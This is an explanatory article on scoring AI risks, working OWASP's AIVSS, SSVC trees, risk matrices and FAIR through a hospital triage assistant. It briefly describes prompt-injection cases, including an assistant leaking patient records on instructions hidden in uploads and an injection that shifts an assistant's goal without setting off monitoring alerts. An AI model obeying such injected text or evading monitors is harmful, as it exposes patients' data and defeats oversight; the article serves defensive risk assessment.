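OWASP's AIVSS adds ten questions about what an AI agent can do with a flaw, which CVSS does not cover. Its premise is that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary weakness. OWASP's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. In a reporting tool that only displays data, such a flaw might score 8.0. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, the same flaw leads to a far worse outcome.

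OWASP presented a draft of AIVSS in November 2025 and expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Version 0.8 followed on 19 March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and still appears to be the latest version as of early December.

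The assessor starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the questions in that version differ from those in 4.0. The assessor then scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the two ends of each scale, with plausible ratings for the triage assistant.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
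| Tools | It has none, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Ordinary language drives its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Staff can trace every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
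| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can alter its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The triage assistant's factor sum is 5.0. The next input is a threat multiplier: 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default. It argues that an attack on an agent is often just text that anyone can paste, and that AI tools can quickly turn a published description into a working attack.

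The formula then raises the score by part of the gap between CVSS and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has tested and can reliably enforce. OWASP tells assessors to use 1.00 unless they can show that the safeguards work.

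For the leak of patient records, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.4, and the result is 8.5. The flood of requests also gets 8.5 if the assessor uses the same ten ratings, although the hospital's matrix had put the leak in a higher band.

Among OWASP's own ten worked cases, the largest uplift is for goal manipulation. An attacker uses prompt injection over several sessions to gradually shift an online assistant's goal, until it gives inaccurate results without setting off monitoring alerts. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is complex, needs someone to take an active part, and does little damage to confidentiality or integrity. The assistant gets 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the rest, which sum to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Without mitigation, adding this to the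 CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the severity from low to high.

OWASP treats such a large uplift as a reason to restrict the agent before patching the flaw. If the owner gave this assistant shorter memory, better logs, narrower context, tighter limits on its output and a fixed configuration, the factor sum could fall to 3.0 and the score to 4.4. This may be the most practical part of the system, because engineers can use the ten ratings to decide which abilities to cut, whatever they think of the final score.

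### What the formula does to the order

Before mitigation, the formula rearranges to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. If F is the factor sum divided by 10 and T is the threat multiplier:

score = CVSS × (1 − FT) + 10FT

In the goal-manipulation case, FT is 0.65 × 0.97, or about 0.63. Every flaw with the same factor sum and multiplier therefore scores above 6.3, however trivial it is, and each extra CVSS point adds only 0.37. The flaw matters less to the score as the agent becomes more capable, as OWASP's ten cases show.

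| Case | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an agent that directs others | 9.4, critical | 9.5 | 10.0, critical |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | 9.4, critical | 9.0 | 9.9, critical |
| Tampered software library | 9.3, critical | 6.5 | 9.7, critical |
| Leftover administrator credentials | 8.7, high | 8.0 | 9.7, critical |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1, high | 8.0 | 9.4, critical |
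| Extortion with a faked identity | 7.4, high | 7.5 | 9.3, critical |
| Shutdown of a city's water supply | 6.9, medium | 7.5 | 9.2, critical |
| Poisoned document store | 5.8, medium | 7.5 | 8.9, high |
| Missing logs | 5.3, medium | 6.5 | 8.3, high |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, low | 6.5 | 7.1, high |

CVSS spreads these ten cases across four bands. AIVSS puts seven in critical and three in high, which gives a team little help in choosing what to fix first. The only two cases that change order are the spreading failures and the extortion, whose CVSS scores were 0.3 apart, although OWASP says amplification can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order.

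The formula may not change the CVSS ranking of flaws within a single agent. If the ten factors describe the agent, every flaw in it has the same factor sum, so with equal multipliers the ranking stays the same. OWASP's cases suggest that the factors instead describe the agent's part in a particular attack. The case of the missing logs scores 0 for language because the fault is in the code, even though the agents may well take instructions in ordinary language. Two careful teams could interpret the factors differently and get different sums, which weakens the main argument for having a formula.

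The water-supply case has a similar problem. The agent cuts off a city's water, but OWASP's assessors recorded high impact on the flawed system and none on any other. With those scores, the case ranks just below the extortion of one chief executive. FIRST counts human safety among the subsequent systems, so another team could reasonably have recorded an impact on them.

Mitigation causes a different problem because it multiplies the whole total. Strong mitigation reduces the tool-misuse case from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the agent's abilities add risk. Because no total can exceed 10, a flaw with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7, so it is always rated medium or low. Strong mitigation would make all ten cases medium.

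One safeguard can also count twice. If a nurse approves every message before the triage assistant sends it, the autonomy rating falls from 1 to 0. This lowers the leak's score only from 8.5 to 8.2, even though the approval could stop most leaks. If the assessor also counts the approval as strong mitigation, the score drops to 5.5. A hospital comparing its scores with a supplier's would need to know which method each had used.

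Other designs avoid some of these problems. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a draft severity scale that Anthropic published in early July 2026 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The assessor rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The sum of the ratings sets a level from 0 to 4. If the first rating is zero, Anthropic stops there and assigns level 0, so a harmless jailbreak doesn't score points for being easy to find. AIVSS, by contrast, gives a nearly harmless flaw in a capable agent a score above 6.

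Anthropic also lets assessors raise the calculated level if they think the ratings understate the danger, but not lower it. The first rating can change over time because it depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have scored highly, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the leading labs have come to a conclusion that vulnerability managers reached years ago.

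### Bands, averages and decision trees

OWASP anticipates several of these objections. It tells assessors to compare bands and ignore the decimals, so 9.4 and 9.7 count as equally urgent, while 6.8 and 7.2 differ because they fall in different bands. This is a sensible way to avoid false precision, but it makes the crowding worse because seven of OWASP's ten cases then tie for first place.

OWASP also warns against averaging scores from different flaws, because the scores are ordinal. The same warning applies to the formula itself, which averages ordinal ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 by dividing their sum by 10. Nobody has shown that full autonomy adds exactly as much danger as full opacity, or that partial autonomy adds exactly half as much as full autonomy.

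OWASP is more open about the mitigation factor, calling its 0.67 limit provisional. The designers agreed on the value and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well safeguards work. They set a limit because they judge that no safeguard can remove all the risk from a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. Companies are already applying the formula. In a worked example from Spektion, a security vendor, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 scores 7.2 with partial mitigation and 8.7 with none, both in the same severity band.

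OWASP's most substantial reply is a second method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An SSVC assessor answers a few questions in a decision tree, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a number. Different organisations can use different trees, because a supplier writing a patch and a hospital installing it face different decisions. OWASP intends the trees to turn its severity bands into decisions for a particular organisation.

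CERT/CC's *AIVSS* contains a draft tree for agents from the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that helps handle reports of software flaws. It has three questions:

- Is there no known method of exploiting the flaw, a public one, or evidence of real attacks?
- Is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
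- Would the damage be contained, significant for a major part of the organisation, or critical to its survival or to public safety?

With three answers to each question, there are 27 combinations. One leads to deferring the repair, seven to making it during scheduled maintenance, 11 to making it sooner ("out-of-cycle") and eight to making it immediately. Anyone who disagrees with an outcome can find the row that produced it and argue about that row, which is harder with a weighted average.

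The triage assistant is a specialist, and attackers have well-known methods for prompt injection, document tampering, request floods and model copying. With those two answers, the draft tree assigns both significant and critical damage to out-of-cycle repair. All four of the hospital's attack risks would probably fall into that category, so the tree separates them no better than the formula. It would separate them if the hospital saw a real attack. For example, evidence that someone was already extracting patient records would move that flaw to immediate repair, whereas AIVSS would raise its score by less than 0.1.

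### Risks with no flaw to score

The table shows where the triage assistant's six risks stand under the three methods.

| Kind of harm | Flaw an attacker could exploit (CVSS and AIVSS) | Microsoft's classification | CERT/CC's draft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | It obeys instructions in uploads | Critical | Out-of-cycle |
| Integrity | Outsiders can alter guideline pages | Probably a content issue | Out-of-cycle |
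| Availability | It accepts unlimited costly requests | Ordinary denial of service | Out-of-cycle |
| Safety | None | Outside its scope | No entry |
| Fairness | None | Outside its scope | No entry |
| Model theft | Clinics can send unlimited queries | Critical if the model is confidential | Out-of-cycle |

The safety and fairness rows have no entry because these failures involve no attacker, so an assessor can't rate the privileges required or the attack complexity. The safety value in CVSS doesn't help, since it records injuries from an exploited flaw. Yet on the hospital's matrix, the safety risk tied for first with the leak.

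An assessor could force such a failure into the formula. OWASP does something similar with the missing logs, where a development error causes the harm and the "attacker" is any ordinary user whose actions go unrecorded. In the same way, the assessor could treat a patient who writes in Portuguese as an attacker with low privileges, and the wrong priority as a loss of integrity. The score would then depend on how easily the patient could reach the assistant and how many tools the assistant had. Neither factor measures how often the assistant places such patients too low in the queue, or how long they then wait.

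## The case for estimating frequencies and losses in numbers

A severity formula applies only to flaws that someone can exploit, so it doesn't cover the triage assistant's own mistakes. Numerical estimates cover both mistakes and attacks. The assessor estimates how many times a year an event happens and how much it costs each time, then multiplies the two to get the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost over many years.

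Much of the case for estimating in numbers consists of criticism of ranked levels. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, described the mathematical limits of risk matrices and concluded that people should use them only with caution. Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, took up this criticism and proposed numerical methods instead. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and advises against using matrices at all. Security analysts who share this view often use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a standard method for breaking a loss into parts they can estimate.

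The table compares the triage assistant's expected losses with its scores on the hospital's matrix.

| Kind of harm | Events a year × loss per event | Expected loss a year | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 × $8 million | $4.0 million | 3×4 = 12 | 7 |
| Fairness | 90 × $30,000 | $2.7 million | 5×2 = 10 | 7 |
| Confidentiality | 0.2 × $5 million | $1.0 million | 3×4 = 12 | 7 |
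| Model theft | 0.08 × $12 million | $0.96 million | 2×5 = 10 | 7 |
| Availability | 6 × $40,000 | $0.24 million | 4×2 = 8 | 6 |
| Integrity | 0.05 × $3 million | $0.15 million | 2×4 = 8 | 6 |

The matrix gave safety and confidentiality the same rating, although safety failures cost four times as much a year as confidentiality failures. It also rated confidentiality above fairness, although fairness failures cost 2.7 times as much as confidentiality failures.

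Another advantage of expected loss is that it stays the same whether the hospital counts the fairness flaw as 90 events or one. The hospital can also add up its expected losses, which total about $9 million a year. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an ISO standard that lists the inability to add up risks as a limitation of matrices.

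### Why multiplying levels can reverse the order

Krisper's basic objection is that ordinal scales allow only ranking. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or distance, where 6 means twice as much as 3. When a team labels "likely" as 4 and "major" as 3, multiplying them looks like a valid calculation, even though the numbers only show rank order.

A risk matrix can rank a larger loss below a smaller one, as in an example Krisper takes from Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The first leak is then a medium risk because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second is a high risk because ten pounds is marginal or critical. But the first leak adds up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the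 second.

The assistant's fairness failures resemble the small leak. Each one does limited harm, and the top frequency level has no upper limit. If the failures rose from 90 a year to 900, the expected loss would grow from $2.7 million to $27 million, but the score would stay at 10.

Matrices can also underrate rare events. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 (2×3) and the plane 4 (4×1), although the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car only 26 (Krisper gives about 100 for the car, which seems to be a slip).

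Adding the levels instead of multiplying them can fix part of the problem. Each of the hospital's levels is ten times the one below, so the level numbers work like logarithms, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original quantities. Vatanpour and colleagues write the rule as log-risk = log-frequency + log-severity. Apart from the open-ended levels at the top and bottom, levels that add up to 7 imply an expected loss between $100,000 and $10 million a year, and levels that add up to 6 imply one between $10,000 and $1 million.

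Multiplying levels gives a higher score to pairs that are closer together, even when their sums are equal. Confidentiality (3 and 4) outranked fairness (5 and 2) only because its product is 12 rather than 10; both pairs add up to 7. Multiplying can also rank a risk below one with a tenth of its expected loss. A $30 million loss with a rate of 0.003 a year scores 1×5 = 5, while a $300,000 loss with a rate of 0.03 a year scores 2×3 = 6, although their expected annual losses are $90,000 and $9,000.

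Adding the levels produces no reversals among the hospital's six risks, but four tie at 7 and two tie at 6. Adding works only because the hospital gave its levels numerical ranges that rise by a constant multiple. If a scale runs from "rare" to "frequent" without such ranges, Krisper's objection applies to adding too.

### Wide levels and sharp edges

Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to very different risks. The cell that contains both safety and confidentiality covers expected losses from $100,000 to $10 million a year, a hundredfold range. The matrix also can't record whether an assessor knows the rate of leaks to within a factor of two or only to within a factor of 50.

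By contrast, a small change in a rate near the edge of a level can change the ranking. Model theft has a rate of 0.08 a year and a score of 10. If the hospital revised the rate to 0.11, the expected loss would rise by $360,000, but the score would jump to 3×5 = 15 and theft would rank first.

Cox also proposed minimum requirements for a matrix, which Krisper explains. One is weak consistency, meaning that every risk in the top band should be larger than every risk in the bottom band. The hospital's matrix fails this requirement. A $9,000 error that happened 2,000 times a year would score 5×1 = 5, a low risk, with an expected loss of $18 million. An $11 million loss that happened 1.1 times a year would score 4×5 = 20, a critical risk, with an expected loss of $12.1 million. More frequency levels at the top would help. Such faults are apparently common in the oil and gas industry, where the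 Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports that most of the papers examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's best-known result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more frequent ones tend to be less severe. The matrix can rank such risks less accurately than a random ordering would.

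Vatanpour and colleagues explain the example behind this, which uses a grid with two levels of frequency and two of severity. A risk that is low on both scales is rated low, and one that is high on only one scale is rated medium. In the example, frequency always equals a constant minus severity.

Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and the boundary between low and high is 0.5 on both scales. A risk with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375, so it falls in the matrix's low cell, and the product of the two is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.65 has a frequency of 0.10, so it falls in a medium cell, but its product is only 0.065. Every low risk in this example has a product above 0.125, and no medium risk does. Dealing with medium risks before low ones would therefore put the smaller risk first every time, while choosing at random would do so half the time.

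Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many, if not most, uses of matrices, because good risk management makes serious events rarer. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but that negative correlation "may be common in practice".

The assistant's risks are negatively correlated too, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is a perfect inverse. Yet the hospital's matrix did much better than chance. It put 11 of the 15 pairs of risks in the same order as expected loss, tied three and reversed one. CDDO's levels ordered nine correctly and tied the other six. The matrix did well here because the expected losses are far apart, with the largest 27 times the smallest.

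Cox also applies a stricter standard, whether the ratings alone establish which risk is larger. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. The hospital's matrix can't do this for any of its 15 pairs, because the ranges of expected loss implied by the levels all overlap. The levels made its 11 correct answers likely but not certain.

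Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data about infections patients can catch from blood transfusions. They took frequencies for 12 infections from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities using criteria from the UK's National Health Service. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but the matrix still ranked every medium risk above every low one. They got a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

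They did find range compression, because the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. However, the severities were judgements, so the test compared the matrix with a partly subjective standard.

### How FAIR breaks a risk into parts

The Open Group, a technology standards consortium with more than 800 member organisations, publishes FAIR as an open standard. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Analysts estimate frequency in two parts:

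loss events a year = threat events a year × chance that a threat event causes a loss

If attackers upload four documents with hidden instructions each year, and 5% of such documents make the assistant send out patient records, the expected number of leaks is 0.2 a year. As with NIST's rating steps, red teaming can measure the 5% success rate but not the number of attacks. An analyst who can't estimate the number of attacks directly can break it down into how often attackers come into contact with the system and how likely they are to act when they do. FAIR lets analysts stop at whatever level they have data for.

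The standard divides losses into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damaged reputation. A leak of records would lead to an investigation, probably to fines, and perhaps to patients going elsewhere. If the model were stolen, the hospital would mostly lose competitive advantage. FAIR separates the direct, or primary, loss from the secondary loss that follows if customers, regulators or the press react.

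Unlike CVSS, FAIR covers errors and failures as well as attacks, so an analyst can include the safety and fairness risks. But it counts only losses to the organisation that owns or is accountable for the asset. A patient's injury counts only if it causes the hospital a loss, for example through a lawsuit. A loss must also be observed before anyone can value it. If a patient waits too long because of the language she writes in and nobody finds out, a strict FAIR analysis includes no loss. The hospital's figure of $30,000 per patient goes beyond the standard because it includes harm to the patient.

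The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) distinguishes safeguards that make losses less frequent from those that make them smaller. With numerical estimates, the hospital can compare both kinds by how much money they would save. Cutting leaks from 0.2 to 0.09 a year would save $550,000 a year, and cutting fairness failures from 90 to 9 a year would save $2.43 million. On the matrix, only the leak repair moved a risk into a lower band. If the two repairs cost about the same, the hospital should start with the fairness repair.

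### Estimating with a range

The cost of a leak of patient records is hard to predict exactly, so The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* calls for a range that the analyst expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. It includes a test from Hubbard to check whether analysts believe their own ranges. The analyst imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. The first pays out if the true value falls within the range, and the second if a spinning wheel stops on black, which covers 90% of its area. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range. The standard also suggests starting with an absurdly wide range and narrowing it, to reduce the influence of the first number that comes to mind.

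Suppose the hospital's analysts settle on $1 million to $25 million for one leak. They choose a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are fairly small and a few are very large. Its parameters follow from the range:

- The median is √(1 × 25) = 5, or $5 million.
- The spread, σ, is ln(25) ÷ 3.29, or about 0.98.
- The mean is $5 million × e^(σ²/2), or about $8.1 million.

A few very large losses raise the mean well above the median, so at 0.2 leaks a year the expected annual loss is $1.6 million, not the $1.0 million from the single figure. The next table shows how likely leaks of different sizes are.

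| Cost of a leak | Share of leaks above this cost | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 100% | 18% |
| $1 million | 95% | 17% |
| $5 million | 50% | 9.5% |
| $10 million | 24% | 4.7% |
| $25 million | 5% | 1.0% |

These chances can be plotted as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of losing more than any given amount. The usual version covers the total loss in a year. That total is harder to calculate by formula because a year can have several leaks, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer randomly generates thousands of imaginary years.

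For each simulated year, the computer draws the number of leaks, draws a cost for each one from the lognormal distribution, and adds the costs. At a rate of 0.2 leaks a year, about 82% of years have none, 16% have one and just under 2% have two or more. The share of years with a total above $10 million is one point on the curve. Here it would be about 5%, slightly more than the 4.7% chance of a single loss that large, because two smaller losses can add up to more than $10 million.

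The Open Group lists the average, the most likely value and a point on the curve among the results an analyst might report. For the leak, the most likely yearly loss is zero and the average is $1.6 million. Either figure alone would give a finance director a poor idea of the risk, so it makes sense to report both along with the curve.

Krisper recommends comparing the curve with the organisation's risk appetite, stated as the loss it will tolerate at each probability. A hospital board might accept a 10% chance of losing more than $5 million in a year but only a 1% chance of losing more than $25 million. Regulators can also set numerical limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

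To simulate all six risks, the computer would add up their losses within each imaginary year. Some of these losses may rise together, as when a faulty update from the model's supplier makes the assistant both less safe and less fair. The Open Group's taxonomy assumes that the risk factors are independent, so a simulation that followed it would probably understate the chance of a very bad year.

### Numerical models of AI risk

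Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of each step between a first fault and the final harm. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted it for general-purpose AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They note that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but an AI model doesn't divide into parts in this way.

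Their assessors instead work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the ways it can act, and the areas of life it could harm. They then trace pathways from the system to the harm and back again. In one pathway, a crafted document in the knowledge base makes the system forward sensitive data to an outsider, much as an upload could make the triage assistant leak records.

Murray and colleagues consider exact probabilities unrealistic for new kinds of event with little or no history. Assessors instead choose bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The researchers call this approach semi-quantitative because the bands feed into a ten-level risk matrix. Assessors have to commit to numbers, but the approach keeps some of the range compression that Cox criticised.

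SaferAI, a research organisation, went further in December 2025 with full numerical models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage as follows:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

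One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to multiply the probabilities of success for each step, so small improvements across the steps compound. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time works 33% of the time. If AI raised each step to 90%, the attack would work 59% of the time.

The researchers estimated each quantity first for attackers without AI, and then for attackers with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the quantities in one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers.

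In seven of the nine models, AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The researchers attribute the fall to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by cutting off the largest losses. The fall may therefore come partly from the estimation method.

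The ransomware model for smaller firms allowed a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was higher, in some cases more than ten times higher. The results for the other eight models may well be too low for the same reason.

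Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. The hospital couldn't use the figures directly, because they describe damage worldwide and assume that defenders don't adapt. But it could use the same four factors to model its own leak and see whether better AI tools would mostly bring more attackers or more successful attacks.

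### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The main objection, which NIST also raises, is that the inputs are often guesses. An assessor with no data can multiply 0.2 leaks by $5 million, get $1.0 million, and present the result as a measurement. Two reasonable-looking sets of inputs can be far apart, as the tenfold disagreement over ransomware shows.

The Open Group distinguishes accuracy from precision. An estimate is accurate if the true value falls within its range, and precise if the range is narrow. An estimate that a Boeing 787's wingspan is exactly 107 feet is precise but wrong. A range of 1 to 1,000 feet is accurate, but too wide to be useful. Analysts should start with a range wide enough to be accurate and narrow it only as far as their evidence allows. The result should have no more significant digits than the least precise input. By this rule, the hospital should treat its estimates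 of $1.0 million for confidentiality and $0.96 million for model theft as equal.

A matrix also relies on guesses. An assessor who rates the leak's likelihood as 3 is estimating that it happens between once a decade and once a year. But the rating doesn't show how uncertain the assessor is, whereas a stated range does and gives colleagues something to dispute. Murray and colleagues add that later evidence can contradict a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage much more easily than a forecast of a "significant" one.

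The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave him 12 probabilities and the reasons for them, after falsifying three of the probabilities. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and did not show that the other nine numbers were right.

Ranges don't remove the problem entirely, because the analyst also has to choose the shape of the distribution. The Open Group recommends a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, for an analyst who knows only the minimum and maximum. With a uniform distribution between $1 million and $25 million, the mean cost of a leak would be $13 million instead of $8.1 million. The expected loss would rise from $1.6 million to $2.6 million, almost as high as the expected loss for fairness, and the yearly chance of a leak costing more than $10 million would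 rise from 4.7% to 12%. A careful analyst would try both distributions and report how much the results change.

The hospital can also check which parts of its ranking would stay the same even if its estimates were far off. If every expected loss in the first table could be three times too high or three times too low, the order of two risks would be certain only if their estimates differed by more than a factor of nine. Four of the 15 pairs meet that condition: safety and fairness each rank above availability and integrity. Better data could change the order of the other 11 pairs, so the hospital should research those estimates further before arguing over the exact ranking.

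## The case for putting the gravest harms first, however unlikely

When risks are ranked by frequency multiplied by loss, one with a terrible outcome can rank low because it is rare. Tampering with the triage assistant's guidelines had the smallest expected loss of the hospital's six risks, because it is likely to happen only about once in 20 years. But if someone deleted the warning signs of a stroke from a guideline page, several patients could die before staff noticed.

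Human rights specialists and many safety engineers would put the gravest harms first. They think neither a low probability nor savings elsewhere can offset a death, discrimination or a catastrophe. Human rights specialists argue that rights belong to individuals, so a benefit to one person doesn't make up for an injury to another. Safety engineers require more severe failures to be rarer; the US, for example, limits how often an aircraft may fail catastrophically. An engineer applying that limit still has to estimate probability, but can't accept extra crashes in exchange for cheaper tickets.

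### Severity as scale, scope and irreversibility

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to every company but aren't legally binding. Under Guiding Principle 24, a company that can't address all its harms at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irreparable if it waited.

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) divides severity into three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is any limit on restoring them to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. A harm can be severe on one of these alone. Compensation remedies a harm only as far as it restores people, so it can make up for a lost wage but not a death. Delay can also make a harm harder to repair. For example, a worker who waits too long for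 a company to reverse an unfair dismissal may have to move away for another job.

For human rights, the United Nations holds that a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm less priority, though it accepts that ordinary risk management treats both probability and severity as primary factors. Probability may help set the order in some circumstances, but severity must dominate. Companies also can't offset a harm with a benefit elsewhere, because human rights have "no equivalent of a carbon off-set". If the triage assistant shortened the wait for most patients, that would not excuse unfair treatment of the rest.

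These principles concern risks to people, which the United Nations separates from risks to the company. The table applies the three criteria to the triage assistant. The ratings are plausible judgements that another team could dispute.

| Kind of harm | Worst plausible harm to one person | People affected | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Death | One patient per event | No |
| Integrity | Death | Every patient advised before staff notice | No |
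| Confidentiality | Exposure of intimate health details | Perhaps thousands of patients | No, as nobody can recall a leaked record |
| Fairness | A longer wait, sometimes with lasting injury | 90 patients a year, all from one group | Partly |
| Availability | A delay | Everyone who needs the assistant during the outage | Mostly, if nurses take over |
| Model theft | None directly | None directly | Mostly, as the hospital loses money |

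Integrity moves from the bottom of the list to beside safety. Model theft, the only risk with the top impact level on the hospital's matrix, drops to last because the hospital itself bears nearly all the loss.

### How HUDERIA applies the criteria to AI

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapted these criteria for AI systems. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its method covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and public bodies and companies can use it voluntarily.

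The method has four elements, which a team can reorder or use in part:

1. The team studies where and how people will use the system, how its developers built it, and what protections surround it. From this it makes a first estimate of each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
2. It consults people whom the system may affect, especially those at most risk or with least influence over the design.
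3. It re-examines each harm in detail, looking for any that it missed.
4. It plans safeguards and remedies, and sets dates for reviewing them.

The first element includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. The team considers whether existing technology or working practices would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups, and whether the data are good enough. The hospital, for instance, would have to ask whether it could shorten waits by hiring more triage nurses.

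To judge scope, the team counts the people affected and estimates how long the effects last, including effects that build up over time. For safeguards, the Council ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring the victims, and finally paying compensation. The hospital could avoid some deaths by sending every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse. Having nurses check a sample of the assistant's decisions would only reduce the number of deaths.

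The Council lets teams decide how to combine the four variables. They may use numbers, a matrix or written rules, and may consider both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many. The Council is also less strict than the United Nations about probability and benefits. A team can stop after the first element if the harms it has found are insignificant or unlikely, and it can weigh a system's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to build it. This spares the owners of harmless systems a lot of work, but a team could also follow HUDERIA and still give a possible death low priority because it is unlikely.

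### The EU AI Act's mixed approach

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Yet the Act sorts systems into classes mostly by what they are for, without requiring anyone to estimate a probability.

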